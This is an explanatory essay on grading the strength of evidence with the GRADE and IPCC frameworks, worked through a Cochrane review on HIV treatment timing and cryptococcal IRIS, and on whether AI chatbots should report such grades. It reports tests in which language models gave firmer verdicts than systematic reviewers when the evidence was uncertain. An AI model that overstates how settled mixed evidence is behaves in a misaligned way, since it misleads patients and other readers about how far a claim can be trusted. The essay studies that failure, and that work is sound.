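# Evidence grading as a standard for AI answers on mixed evidence

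## How a body of evidence is graded

Evidence grading means rating how strongly a body of research supports a conclusion. Medicine, climate science and parts of social policy have formal schemes for it. A review or assessment that rates each of its conclusions this way is a graded synthesis. Its readers can tell a finding that rests on large, consistent trials from one that rests on a few weak ones. People now ask AI chatbots and research tools the same kinds of questions, and it is unsettled whether those systems should also grade the evidence behind their answers. This matters most when the evidence is mixed, meaning that studies of the same empirical question differ in results, quality or both.

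One such question comes from HIV medicine and concerns cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection of the brain and its membranes that mostly affects people with weak immune systems. Patients who also have HIV need antiretroviral therapy, which suppresses the virus and lets the immune system recover. But the recovering immune system may attack the fungus so strongly that the patient gets worse and sometimes dies, a reaction called immune reconstitution inflammatory syndrome (IRIS). The question is whether starting antiretroviral therapy early, within four weeks of the first antifungal drugs, raises the risk of cryptococcal IRIS compared with starting later.

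By August 2017, two randomised trials had counted cases of immune reconstitution inflammatory syndrome (IRIS). In Botswana, 7 of the 14 people who started treatment early developed IRIS, and none of the 14 who started late did. In a larger trial in Uganda and South Africa, 17 of 88 early starters and 9 of 89 late starters developed it. Eshun-Wilson, Okwen and colleagues (2018) combined the two trials in *Early versus delayed antiretroviral treatment in HIV-positive people with cryptococcal meningitis*, a review for Cochrane, an international non-profit whose volunteers review health care research. They were uncertain whether early treatment increases or reduces IRIS.

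A language model given the same two studies reached a firmer conclusion than the Cochrane team. Its reply cited one article that found no significant difference and another that found a significantly higher risk, and concluded "higher". *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) gives this exchange as an example in its tests of 25 models from the generation of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1. The Cochrane team stopped short of answering "higher" because of what it did between reading the trials and writing its conclusion.

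### From separate studies to one estimate

A systematic review uses a stated method to search for all the studies of a question, then appraises them and combines their findings. Eshun-Wilson and colleagues admitted only randomised trials that compared an early with a delayed start. They searched three databases, two trial registries and the abstracts of two conferences, in any language, and retrieved 314 records, or 273 after removing duplicates. Two authors separately screened the titles and abstracts and then read 13 records in full, with a third to settle disagreements. Four trials with 294 participants remained, and only two had recorded cryptococcal IRIS.

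Which studies reviewers include can change the answer. In several cohort studies, where doctors chose when to treat each patient, researchers had found no link between early treatment and death. The pooled trials pointed to more deaths among patients treated early. The reviewers suspected that the results differed because doctors in the cohort studies had chosen different sorts of patients for early treatment than for later treatment.

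A meta-analysis statistically pools the results of several studies into one estimate. For an outcome that either happens or does not, the usual measure is the risk ratio, which is the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In the larger trial, the risks were 19.3% and 10.1%, which gives a ratio of 1.91. The Botswana trial had no cases among late starters, so calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero. The standard correction is to add half a case to every cell of the table, which gives 7.5/15 divided by 0.5/15, or 15.

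Each ratio comes with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data. The interval runs from 0.94 to 239.81 for the Botswana trial and from 0.90 to 4.05 for the larger one. Both intervals include 1, so on the reviewers' calculation neither trial rules out that timing makes no difference, although the model treated one of the two as a significant result.

To pool the trials, the reviewers gave the more precise one a greater weight (69.8% against 30.2%) and averaged the logarithms of the ratios:

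exp(0.698 × ln 1.91 + 0.302 × ln 15) ≈ 3.56

The interval around 3.56 runs from 0.51 to 25.02, or from about half the risk to about twenty-five times the risk. In absolute terms, 87 of every 1,000 late starters would develop IRIS. For early starters the best estimate is 311, with an interval from 45 to the full 1,000. The team pooled the trials with a random-effects model, which widens the interval because it allows the true effect to vary from trial to trial. They also report an I² of 54%, which is the share of the variation between trials that chance alone does not explain.

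When reviewers pool trials, they treat each trial's numbers as sound. They therefore judge each study's risk of bias, which is the likelihood that flaws in its design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth. The Cochrane team looked at how each trial generated its random sequence, whether it concealed the next assignment from the staff who enrolled patients, who knew which treatment a patient received, how much outcome data was missing, whether the researchers reported all planned outcomes, and whether anything else seemed wrong.

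Patients and doctors in all four trials knew which group each patient was in. This hardly affects the count of deaths, which need no interpretation, but IRIS is a diagnosis, and a doctor who expects early treatment to provoke it may diagnose it more often. In the larger trial, a panel of three physicians made the diagnosis without knowing the patient's group. The assessors in the Botswana trial, which found the dramatic ratio, did know, so its measurement of IRIS is weaker.

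Another difficulty was that patients who died before starting HIV treatment could not develop IRIS, so the reviewers reran the analysis under several assumptions about what would have happened to them. The pooled ratio ranged from 1.56 to 3.73, and the interval included 1 every time.

### GRADE

The most widely used scheme for rating a body of evidence in health care is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, it began in 2000 as an informal collaboration among people who saw shortcomings in existing grading systems. More than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use it. GRADE rates the certainty of evidence, which the group defines as the certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a particular threshold or within a particular range.

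Reviewers rate the evidence for one outcome at a time. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating. Evidence from observational studies, where treatment isn't randomly assigned, starts lower by convention. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating, and three of them reduced it by at least one level for the IRIS result.

| Reason to rate down | What reviewers look for | Deduction for the IRIS result |
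|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the design or conduct of the studies | One level: the Botswana assessors knew each patient's group |
| Imprecision | Wide intervals, few events | Two levels: a very wide interval and only 33 cases in all |
| Indirectness | A gap between what the studies measured and what the question asks | One level: the diagnosis of IRIS is subjective even with a case definition |
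| Inconsistency | Results that differ for no known reason | None |
| Publication bias | Studies missing from the record because of their results | None: no sign of it, though there were too few trials for a formal test |

The deductions total four levels, one more than the three steps from the top of the scale to the bottom, so the rating is very low.

Three features can raise a rating, and they matter mainly for observational studies. The first is a large effect. The second is a dose–response gradient, where more of the treatment goes with more of the effect. The third is that any remaining bias would probably have worked against the effect the researchers saw.

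The scale has four levels of certainty. High means the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to their estimate. Moderate means the true effect is probably close but could be substantially different. Low means it may be substantially different, and very low means it probably is. The very low rating for IRIS therefore means that the true ratio is probably well above or well below the estimate of 3.56.

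Reviewers use a good deal of judgement in deciding how much to deduct. For deaths, Eshun-Wilson and colleagues pooled four trials into a risk ratio of 1.42 (interval 1.02 to 1.97) and rated the certainty low. They deducted a full level for imprecision, half a level because one trial contained arithmetical errors and other irregularities, and another half because the trials used different drugs and methods. Half-levels record borderline calls and are not part of the four categories. The team deducted for differences between trials in the result for deaths, where I² was only 13%, but not in the result for IRIS, where it was 54%. GRADE requires reviewers to show such choices, and another competent team could reasonably make some of them differently.

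The working group requires anyone who claims to have used the scheme to consider every reason for rating the evidence down or up, rate each important outcome separately and base the evidence tables on systematic reviews. It also discourages modified versions of the scheme. A person or program that labels evidence "low certainty" after reading a few abstracts would not meet these conditions.

Because the rating belongs to an outcome, one treatment can carry several. Saif-Ur-Rahman, Mamun and colleagues (2024), in *Oral killed cholera vaccines for preventing cholera*, reviewed five trials of two vaccines, Dukoral and Shanchol, with 462,754 participants. They express the benefit as vaccine effectiveness, the percentage of cases that the vaccine prevents, which is 1 minus the risk ratio. Some of their results:

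| Vaccine | Outcome and follow-up | Effectiveness (95% interval) | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dukoral, two doses with or without a booster | Cholera, up to 2 years | 76% (35 to 92) | 2 | High |
| Shanchol, two doses | Cholera, 1 year | 37% (15 to 53) | 2 | High |
| Shanchol, two doses | Cholera, 2 years | 64% (19 to 84) | 2 | Moderate |
| Shanchol, two doses | Cholera, 5 years | 80% (74 to 85) | 1 | High |
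| Shanchol, one dose | Cholera, 6 months | 40% (23 to 53) | 1 | High |
| Shanchol, one dose | Severe cholera, 6 months | 63% (50 to 72) | 1 | High |

The figures for two doses of Shanchol come from different sets of trials at different times, and the five-year result comes from a single trial. The figures rise with time, which is unexpected for a vaccine, but this doesn't show that protection strengthens over the years.

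The one moderate rating is for the two-year result. The reviewers took off a level for inconsistency, explaining in a note that the trials differed in how large the benefit was. A reader should be moderately certain that the vaccine prevents roughly 64% of cases, but could reasonably be more certain that it prevents some, because the whole interval is on the side of benefit. GRADE defines certainty relative to a threshold or range, so a grade is hard to interpret without knowing which one the reviewers had in mind.

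This kind of detail is quickly lost when others summarise a review. Käypä hoito's *Oral vaccines for preventing cholera* (2024), a Finnish evidence summary of the same review, gives only one grade, B, and one estimate, that 50 to 60% of episodes are prevented over the first two years. Another team may also include different evidence. *Protection from killed whole-cell cholera vaccines*, a meta-analysis with a search up to March 2024, covers observational studies as well as trials and models how protection changes with time since vaccination.

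GRADE separates the certainty of evidence from the strength of a recommendation. A recommendation is either strong or conditional, and either for or against. The panel making it must weigh benefits against harms and consider how much patients value each outcome, and may also consider cost, equity, acceptability and feasibility. The panel may therefore make only a conditional recommendation despite good evidence if the benefit is trivial, and it may act on poor evidence of a harm if that harm is grave.

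The timing of HIV treatment in people with cryptococcal meningitis is an example of acting on poor evidence. The *Guidelines for antiretroviral therapy in HIV-1 infected adults and adolescents 2014, Thailand* call the evidence for early or late treatment insufficient but still recommend a delay of four to six weeks. Eshun-Wilson and colleagues gave the evidence on deaths a low rating and nevertheless urged guideline writers to give serious weight to the possible harm. An answer that reported only the grade would leave out the recommendation a doctor needs.

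### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, works with a different sort of evidence. There is only one Earth, so it has no control group, and IPCC authors have to combine observations, physical theory, computer models and expert judgement. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave them two scales.

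To set a confidence level, authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence increases with both ratings and has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. Authors may assign different confidence levels to findings with the same two ratings, provided that they write a "traceable account" of their reasoning in the chapter. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report those ratings without a confidence level. If the evidence is overwhelming, they may state the finding as fact.

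The likelihood scale is for probabilities, and each term has a numerical range.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so "likely" does not exclude a probability of 95%. "About as likely as not" states a probability, and Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid using it to express a lack of knowledge. Authors should normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and they need not then state the confidence. A reader who sees "likely" on its own is meant to infer that confidence in the finding is at least high.

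The two scales measure different things. For example, one can have very high confidence, from theory and long experience, that a coin is about as likely as not to land heads. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore tell authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". This was a change from the panel's 2007 assessment, in which "very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct.

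In their guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each author who rates the evidence write down a personal assessment before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They also ask authors to be careful how they word probabilities, because people take a 10% chance of dying as worse news than a 90% chance of surviving.

Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, noted that the IPCC had not updated the framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were unclear. He interviewed IPCC authors, who assign the ratings, about three special reports and found persistent confusion among them.

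### Size, certainty, probability and truth

People make mistakes in arguments about graded answers when they confuse how large an effect is, how certain the estimate is, how probable a claim is, and whether the claim is true.

The evidence for a large effect can be less certain than the evidence for a small one. In the cholera review, two doses of Shanchol prevented 37% of cases at one year, with high certainty, and 64% at two years, with moderate certainty. The estimate for IRIS is larger than either, at more than three times the risk, but the evidence for it is the weakest of the three. "Strong evidence" of an effect is easily misread as meaning that the effect is large.

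Certainty also differs from probability, though the difference is harder to see. The review's test statistic for the pooled IRIS result is 1.28. If a doctor with no prior opinion took that result at face value, the usual normal approximation would put the probability that early treatment raises the risk at about 90%. That is too high, because the calculation treats the Botswana diagnoses as reliable and uses only two trials to estimate how much results vary between trials. But a doctor who allowed for those faults might still think an increase more likely than not, while fully accepting the grade of very low.

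So the model's "higher" may be the better guess about the direction of the effect, but its answer doesn't indicate how little evidence supports that guess. Equally, "uncertain" may not give a patient all the information the two trials offer. GRADE defines its levels in words, without numbers, so a reader cannot work out a probability from the word "low".

A grade is separate from the truth of the claim it rates. Early treatment either raises the risk of cryptococcal IRIS in a given group of patients or it does not. In 2013 an earlier edition of the Cochrane review suggested that the risk was higher. In 2018 a new team, with more trials and a stricter use of GRADE, judged the effect uncertain, though the biology had not changed. *The Effect of Early vs. Deferred Antiretroviral Therapy Initiation in HIV-Infected Patients* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reported a further randomised trial,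 from China, four years after the reviewers closed their search. A grade describes the evidence up to a certain date, so an answer that repeats the grade without the date may already be outdated.

A claim can also be true for only some patients. *Clinical features and prognostic factors of cryptococcal infections in HIV-infected patients* describes the best time to start treatment as still controversial. It contrasts an African trial, in which mortality was 15 percentage points higher with early treatment, with American and European cohorts that had no significant increase.

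### Statistics for checking a reviewer

Researchers use a few standard measures to compare AI systems with human reviewers. Two of them apply to screening, the step at which reviewers decide which records to keep. Sensitivity is the share of eligible studies that the screening keeps, and specificity is the share of ineligible ones that it rejects. In the HIV review, 6 of the 273 records were eligible. A program that kept five of those and rejected everything else would have a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 83%. It would have sorted 272 of the 273 records correctly, but the eligible report it missed might still change the review's conclusion.

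Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what would be expected by chance. It equals (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two raters each judge 90% of trials to be at low risk of bias. They would agree on 82% of the trials by chance alone, so if they agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44.

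Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them should prove correct. Well-calibrated answers can still be uninformative. Someone who says 50% to every question in a set where half the claims are true is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling the true claims from the false ones. The climate panel uses "calibrated language" in a different sense, to mean a vocabulary with fixed meanings, and the name does not mean that its "likely" outcomes occur as often as stated. Nobody can check the calibration of GRADE's four levels without first deciding what percentage each level stands for.

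## The case for AI answers that report a grade

An AI system could include an evidence grade in its answer in two ways. The first is deference, in which the system finds the best published synthesis of the question and reports the reviewers' conclusion and grade instead of its own judgement. The second is grading by rule, in which the system collects the studies and rates them itself under published rules. Deference requires a good search and faithful copying. Grading by rule requires most of the skills of a review team, but it would extend grading to questions that no review team has taken up.

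### Deferring to a published review

The model first has to make the question precise enough to match it to a review. For the IRIS question, that means specifying the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. The outcome needs particular care because Eshun-Wilson and colleagues rated the evidence on deaths as low and the evidence on IRIS as very low. A model that copied the rating for deaths would overstate the evidence on IRIS.

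The model then searches for syntheses and picks one. It should look for the latest edition, because the Cochrane review's conclusion changed between its 2013 and 2018 editions. It should also open the review itself, since summaries lose detail, as the Finnish summary did when it gave a single grade to the cholera review. Finally, it reports the conclusion and grade along with the date of the search and the scope of the review. For IRIS, the answer might read:

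> It is uncertain whether starting antiretroviral therapy within four weeks raises or lowers the risk of cryptococcal IRIS, compared with starting later. A Cochrane team reached this conclusion in 2018 and rated the certainty of the evidence very low. They found two randomised trials that counted cases, with 205 patients in Botswana, Uganda and South Africa. They marked the evidence down because there were only 33 cases, the diagnosis of IRIS is partly subjective, and the assessors in one trial knew which patients had started early. Their search ended in August 2017, and researchers have published at least one further trial of early treatment since.

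The last clause goes beyond the review, so the model has to look for later trials to write it, although it does not have to appraise them. Without the date and the warning, someone asking in 2026 could mistake an eight-year-old rating for a current one.

A model that defers to published syntheses has no grade to report when nobody has published one. It can still report that it found no synthesis, which is useful to know.

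### Grading the studies by rule

A model that grades the studies itself has to do the review first, since the GRADE Working Group accepts ratings only when they rest on a systematic review. It works through every step from the search to the pooled estimate and then applies the rules for rating. If it found the same two trials and made the same judgements as the Cochrane team, its answer might read:

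> The certainty of the evidence is very low. Two randomised trials with 205 patients give a pooled risk ratio of 3.56 (95% interval 0.51 to 25.02), so early treatment could halve the risk of cryptococcal IRIS or multiply it by twenty-five. The rating starts at high because the evidence comes from randomised trials. It drops one level because the assessors in one trial knew each patient's group, two because the interval is very wide and there were only 33 cases, and one because the diagnosis is subjective. This program made the rating under its published rules, and no human reviewer has checked it.

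A search today would also find the trial from China that Zhao and colleagues published in 2021. The model would have to assess whether that trial measured IRIS in a comparable way and, if so, pool the results again. Its grade might therefore differ from the Cochrane team's even if neither made a mistake.

The rules would have to be more detailed than GRADE's own guidance, which leaves borderline calls to the reviewers. For example, the Cochrane team lowered the rating for deaths from high to low by deducting one full level and two half-levels. A program that rounded each half-level down would deduct only one level and report moderate certainty, while one that rounded each half-level up would deduct three and report very low certainty. Whoever writes the rules has to decide in advance how to treat half-levels, and that choice affects every answer.

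A program that could grade evidence reliably would be able to cover the studies that human assessors leave out and update its ratings when new studies appeared. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) cites evidence that the studies in the IPCC's first assessment report equalled about 60% of the climate studies in the Web of Science, a large index of research. By the sixth assessment, the figure was around 15%. Some of that fall may reflect a preference for better studies, but the literature has also grown beyond what assessors can cover, and each assessment cycle takes five to seven years.

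### Reasons for reporting a grade

The most basic reason to report a grade is that readers need to know how strong the evidence for a claim is. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) contrasts a recommendation based on several large randomised trials with one based on a single small study or on expert opinion. If a model states both with the same confidence, readers cannot tell which has stronger support. In Polzak and colleagues' example, a model answered the IRIS question with "Higher", which does not indicate how strong the evidence is.

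Readers can also check a grade that comes from a public method. Someone who doubts the "very low" for IRIS can open the Cochrane review and dispute a particular deduction. They might argue that the review team counted nearly the same worry twice, once as risk of bias because the assessors knew the patients' groups and once as indirectness because the diagnosis is subjective. The objection is reasonable but would not change the grade, because the other three levels deducted are enough to bring it down to very low. An answer that only called the evidence "mixed" would give this reader no specific judgment to check.

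Another reason is political. A company that decides topic by topic which findings its model should present as settled will face accusations of bias, some of them justified. GRADE's five reasons for rating down evidence were chosen without regard to any particular controversy, and they apply equally to a treatment that one party likes and a treatment that it dislikes. The same consistency is harder to achieve across fields. A model that defers to each field's own grades would report GRADE's "high certainty" on vaccines and the IPCC's "high confidence" on sea level, and those terms come from different procedures. Using GRADE for everything would give a single scale, but GRADE starts observational evidence at a lower rating, and much of climate science has no randomised trials.

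Deferring to human graders has its own advantage because they have read the studies. Details that are easy to miss in an abstract, such as what the Botswana assessors knew, can determine how far to trust a result. Readers also know whom to hold responsible for the judgement. These advantages don't establish that deferring to graders makes an answer truthful.

A model asked to grade the strength of evidence without a review to consult or rules to follow may do no better than guessing. In a test published in June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh gave short clinical claims to 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and told them to choose one of four grades. The models had at most 70 billion parameters and included versions of Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. Without examples to follow, six gave no usable set of grades. The other sixteen had a median accuracy of 22%, compared with 25% for random guessing,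 and their grades had almost no correlation with the reference grades. Adding eight worked examples to the instructions left the median accuracy at 22%.

The test was harsh because the models saw only the claim and none of the studies behind it. About 96% of the reference grades came from an automated database that scores single trials for risk of bias, whereas GRADE rates a body of evidence. Tayebi Arasteh divided those scores into bands by rank, and a reader could hardly infer the bands from one sentence. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial systems of the time. The result suggests that developers cannot get a meaningful grade just by adding "state the strength of the evidence" to a model's instructions, but it does not count against a model that reads the trials and follows rules.

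Tayebi Arasteh also trained a simple statistical classifier to predict the grade from each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a claim. The classifier was right 47% of the time at the median. That is well above 22%, but a program that always answered "low" would have been right 49% of the time, because nearly half of the test claims had that grade. The classifier scored about 72 on a measure that doesn't reward always giving the same answer, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It therefore detected a real signal, but much of that signal came from the wording of the claims, and it did not carry over to new topics or to other grading schemes. A grade read from a model's activations would also lack the visible reasons that make a published grade worth having.

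### Who is working towards graded answers

The GRADE Working Group is building an official tool for automated rating, called GRADErater. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled GRADE*, set out seven principles for it:

- compliance with current GRADE guidance
- transparency
- human oversight
- implementation of decision rules
- ease of use
- understandability
- continuous improvement

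The developers used official GRADE documents to write decision rules for each of GRADE's reasons for changing a rating, and GRADE experts validated the rules. The rules cover meta-analyses that compare two treatments and network meta-analyses, which compare several at once. A first version is online, and the team is evaluating its rules and interface. They will then revise this version, present it to the working group and seek formal approval. They plan to add features that use generative AI later.

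GRADErater could supply much of what grading by rule requires, especially public answers to questions such as how to treat half-levels. But Sousa-Pinto and colleagues describe it as a tool that supports people who rate evidence. A chatbot that applied the same rules with nobody checking the result would depart from their principle of human oversight.

Miersch and Minx, in *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, argue that assessments of climate solutions often fall well short of the standards of the health sciences, and that unclear justifications confuse their users. They examined how the current IPCC report represents systematic reviews on cutting emissions, then tested and refined a framework with IPCC authors and other stakeholders. The framework offers guidance on defining the specific question, summarising the evidence in a structured way, assessing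 and communicating certainty according to the IPCC's principles, and leaving a traceable account of how the authors generated the evidence. The IPCC would keep its own scales but apply them with the rigour of GRADE.

Miersch and Minx contend that the reasons behind the IPCC authors' confidence levels are hard to trace. They do not discuss chatbots, but if they are right, readers cannot check those reasons when a model defers to the IPCC and repeats its confidence levels. The confusion that Janzwood found among IPCC authors adds to this concern. Better-documented ratings would make deference on climate questions easier to defend.

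Al Khourdajie proposes two roles in which the IPCC could use AI. As a "producer", it would run validated tools itself, for example to screen papers or map the topics in a literature, but would not automate synthesis. As an "assessor", it would treat AI-made analyses in peer-reviewed journals like any other publication, and IPCC authors would need the expertise to judge the methods. Both roles raise a problem for the confidence ratings, which depend on the amount and consistency of the evidence. If a screening tool tends to miss research from certain regions or languages, the remaining studies may agree with one another more than the full literature does, and IPCC authors may report too much confidence.

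Of these proposals, one in the same essay comes closest to deference in a chatbot. IPCC reports are hard to search because they are so long. Two of the main reports in the last cycle exceed 2,000 pages and another exceeds 3,000. Developers have already built chatbots on them, and Al Khourdajie asks those developers to extract key findings word for word, keep the uncertainty terms attached to them, attribute the source clearly and explain the tool's limitations. One such chatbot, ChatClimate, uses the sixth assessment as its main source and tries to keep the references and confidence levels.

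Al Khourdajie doubts that engineering alone can secure this. Retrieving the relevant report before answering can reduce simple factual errors, but the essay treats the loss of calibrated language as an inherent weakness of current language models, which may drop a finding's qualifiers when paraphrasing it. Copying findings verbatim, as the essay recommends, would avoid some of that loss. Al Khourdajie firmly rejects grading by rule, arguing that the AI literature tools of 2025 could not appraise the quality of studies or weigh conflicting findings, and that experts should do the core synthesis.

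GRADErater is for people who rate health evidence, Miersch and Minx address IPCC authors, and Al Khourdajie's advice to developers covers tools built on IPCC reports. None of these three projects is a proposal for general-purpose chatbots to grade their answers across medicine, climate and social policy.

### What governments and OpenAI ask for now

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), already restricts United States federal agencies to buying language models built on two principles, ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking". The second requires models to be truthful, prioritize scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

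The order sets no scale for that uncertainty. It also directs the officials who implement it to avoid being too prescriptive and to give vendors latitude in how they comply. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's memorandum implementing the order, repeats the wording on uncertainty and sets no scale either. The Department of Energy (2026) has since said that agencies must enforce the two principles when they buy language models.

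Most of the memorandum concerns what agencies should ask of vendors. They must at least request an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask about a model's standing instructions for responding when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, scores that compare its performance on ambiguous and straightforward questions, and features that make it cite its sources. An official could learn a good deal from these disclosures about how a vendor handles mixed evidence, but Vought gives no standard for judging whether a particular answer expressed the right amount of uncertainty.

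A grade would help to fill that gap. One answer might read "early treatment probably raises the risk of IRIS, though the evidence is limited", and another "studies disagree". Both acknowledge uncertainty, so both arguably comply with the order, but they leave a patient with different impressions. The same vague caveat could accompany the one-year result for the cholera vaccine Shanchol, which reviewers rated high. If vendors committed to reporting the grade in the latest systematic review, an agency could check a sample of answers against the reviews. Because the order favors latitude, the government is unlikely to impose such a test, but a vendor could adopt it voluntarily.

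OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents it partly as a target, so a rule in the Spec doesn't prove that the models already follow it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in the February 2025 version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Express uncertainty". The rule on uncertainty was a guideline, the lowest of the Spec's levels of authority, so developers or users could override it.

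In an example from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user requests a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful. The model answer, which OpenAI marks as compliant, cites "major medical bodies" for the finding that the practice lacks scientific validity and is linked to anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts. This answer partly defers to outside experts, but it names none of them and gives no review, date or grade. A full account of the evidence might have been out of place because the user wanted an argument, but a reader who wanted to check the claim would not know where to begin.

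OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe four revisions of the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. The latest clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes mention no scale for the strength of evidence in any of the four revisions, though they don't list every edit.

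## The case for probabilities, ungraded accounts and human judgement

Someone can accept that readers need to know how strong the evidence is and still think a grade is the wrong way to tell them. A model could instead state a probability, describe the studies and the disputes over them without an overall rating, or leave the rating of evidence to people. Under each policy, the model would answer the IRIS question differently.

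### Stating a probability

A patient who asks whether early treatment raises the risk of IRIS wants to know which answer is more likely. "Very low certainty" doesn't tell them, because the same grade could go with evidence that leans towards harm, towards benefit or neither way. A probability gives the direction at once:

> There is roughly an 80% chance that starting antiretroviral therapy within four weeks raises the risk of cryptococcal IRIS. Both trials that counted cases found more among early starters, which at face value would support about 90%. The estimate is lower because there were only 33 cases and the assessors in one trial knew who had started early. The claim would count as false if a large trial with blinded assessors found no increase.

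The 80% is only an illustration, since no formula converts those faults into a deduction of ten percentage points.

Probabilities can also build up a track record. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to each of 100 claims, and 70 of them prove true. Its answers are calibrated. The Brier score takes the gap between each probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), squares it and averages the squares:

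(70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7²) / 100 = 0.21

Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. If the model had said 0.95 for all 100 claims, it would have scored 0.27, which is worse than saying 50% throughout. A model also scores better if it can tell strong claims from weak ones. Suppose it gave 0.9 to 60 of the claims, of which 54 were true, and 0.4 to the other 40, of which 16 were true. It would still be calibrated, but its score would improve to 0.15.

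GRADE doesn't assign numbers to its levels, so two people who chose different numbers for "low" would score the same reviewers differently. A developer whose model states probabilities could publish its Brier score, and customers could compare it with a competitor's score on the same claims.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, has a clause that favours this view. The version online in June 2026 lists calibration as a component of honesty. Anthropic wants Claude's uncertainty to rest on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and wants Claude to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The clause doesn't require numbers. But a model that put the chance of harm at 80% and told the patient only that a Cochrane team was uncertain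 would arguably be conveying less confidence than it had.

The clause's usefulness depends on how good the model's estimates are, and the published evidence on that is indirect. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Manning, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three sets of quiz-type questions. The confidence that the models stated in words or numbers was typically better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned internally to their answers, often with about half the calibration error. But the baseline was poor. If the average gap between confidence and accuracy were 20 percentage points, halving it would still leave 10. Unlike the IRIS question, quiz questions also have known answers, which a model may have seen in training.

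Polzak and colleagues came closer to testing models on mixed evidence in May 2025, although they asked for verdicts rather than probabilities. Each model received the studies behind a Cochrane conclusion and chose between "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". The models did worst when the reviewers' answer was "uncertain effect", often choosing a firmer answer that looked plausible. DeepSeek V3, the most accurate model, matched the reviewers 92% of the time when every study on its own supported their answer, but only 41% when none did.

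A model with these habits might well state probabilities that are too extreme when studies conflict. The test can't confirm this, because "uncertain effect" describes the evidence, and a model that answered "higher" may have been right about the actual effect. Both tests also used models that developers have since replaced.

Defenders of grades reply that scoring a probability requires finding out whether the claim was true. For IRIS, that would take a large trial that may never happen. Developers would therefore have to score their models mostly on settled questions, and good calibration on those might not carry over to questions on which studies still disagree.

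A probability also depends on the same judgement calls as a grade, but doesn't show them. The 90% for IRIS comes from the Cochrane team's random-effects model. A fixed-effect model, which assumes one true effect for all trials, gives a risk ratio of 2.20 for the same two trials, with an interval from 1.06 to 4.55, and the probability of harm rises to about 98%. A reader who saw only "98%" couldn't tell how much of it came from the choice of model.

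A single number also doesn't show how easily new evidence could change it. An estimate of 80% might fall below 50% after one more trial if it rests on two small trials, but would hardly change if it rests on twenty large ones.

Some philosophers have tried to give readers both a probability and an indication of how well supported it is. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* examines a proposal by Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill for combining the climate panel's two scales. Authors would sort all the probability distributions they consider possible for a quantity into tiers of plausibility. They would then report the range of probabilities within the top tier and, with higher confidence, a second range that also covers the next tier.

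The proposal's example is whether doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 6°C. The two most plausible distributions put the chance at almost zero and just under 10%. The outcome would therefore be rated "very unlikely", with medium confidence. Including the second tier would raise the confidence, but the range would either stay the same or widen.

The essay's main objection is that IPCC authors have no such set of distributions to sort. Most published distributions for this quantity use only part of the evidence, such as ancient climates or the modern temperature record, so a range taken across them would not describe what anyone should believe given all the evidence. Very few researchers have combined every line of evidence into one distribution, even though this quantity is unusually well studied.

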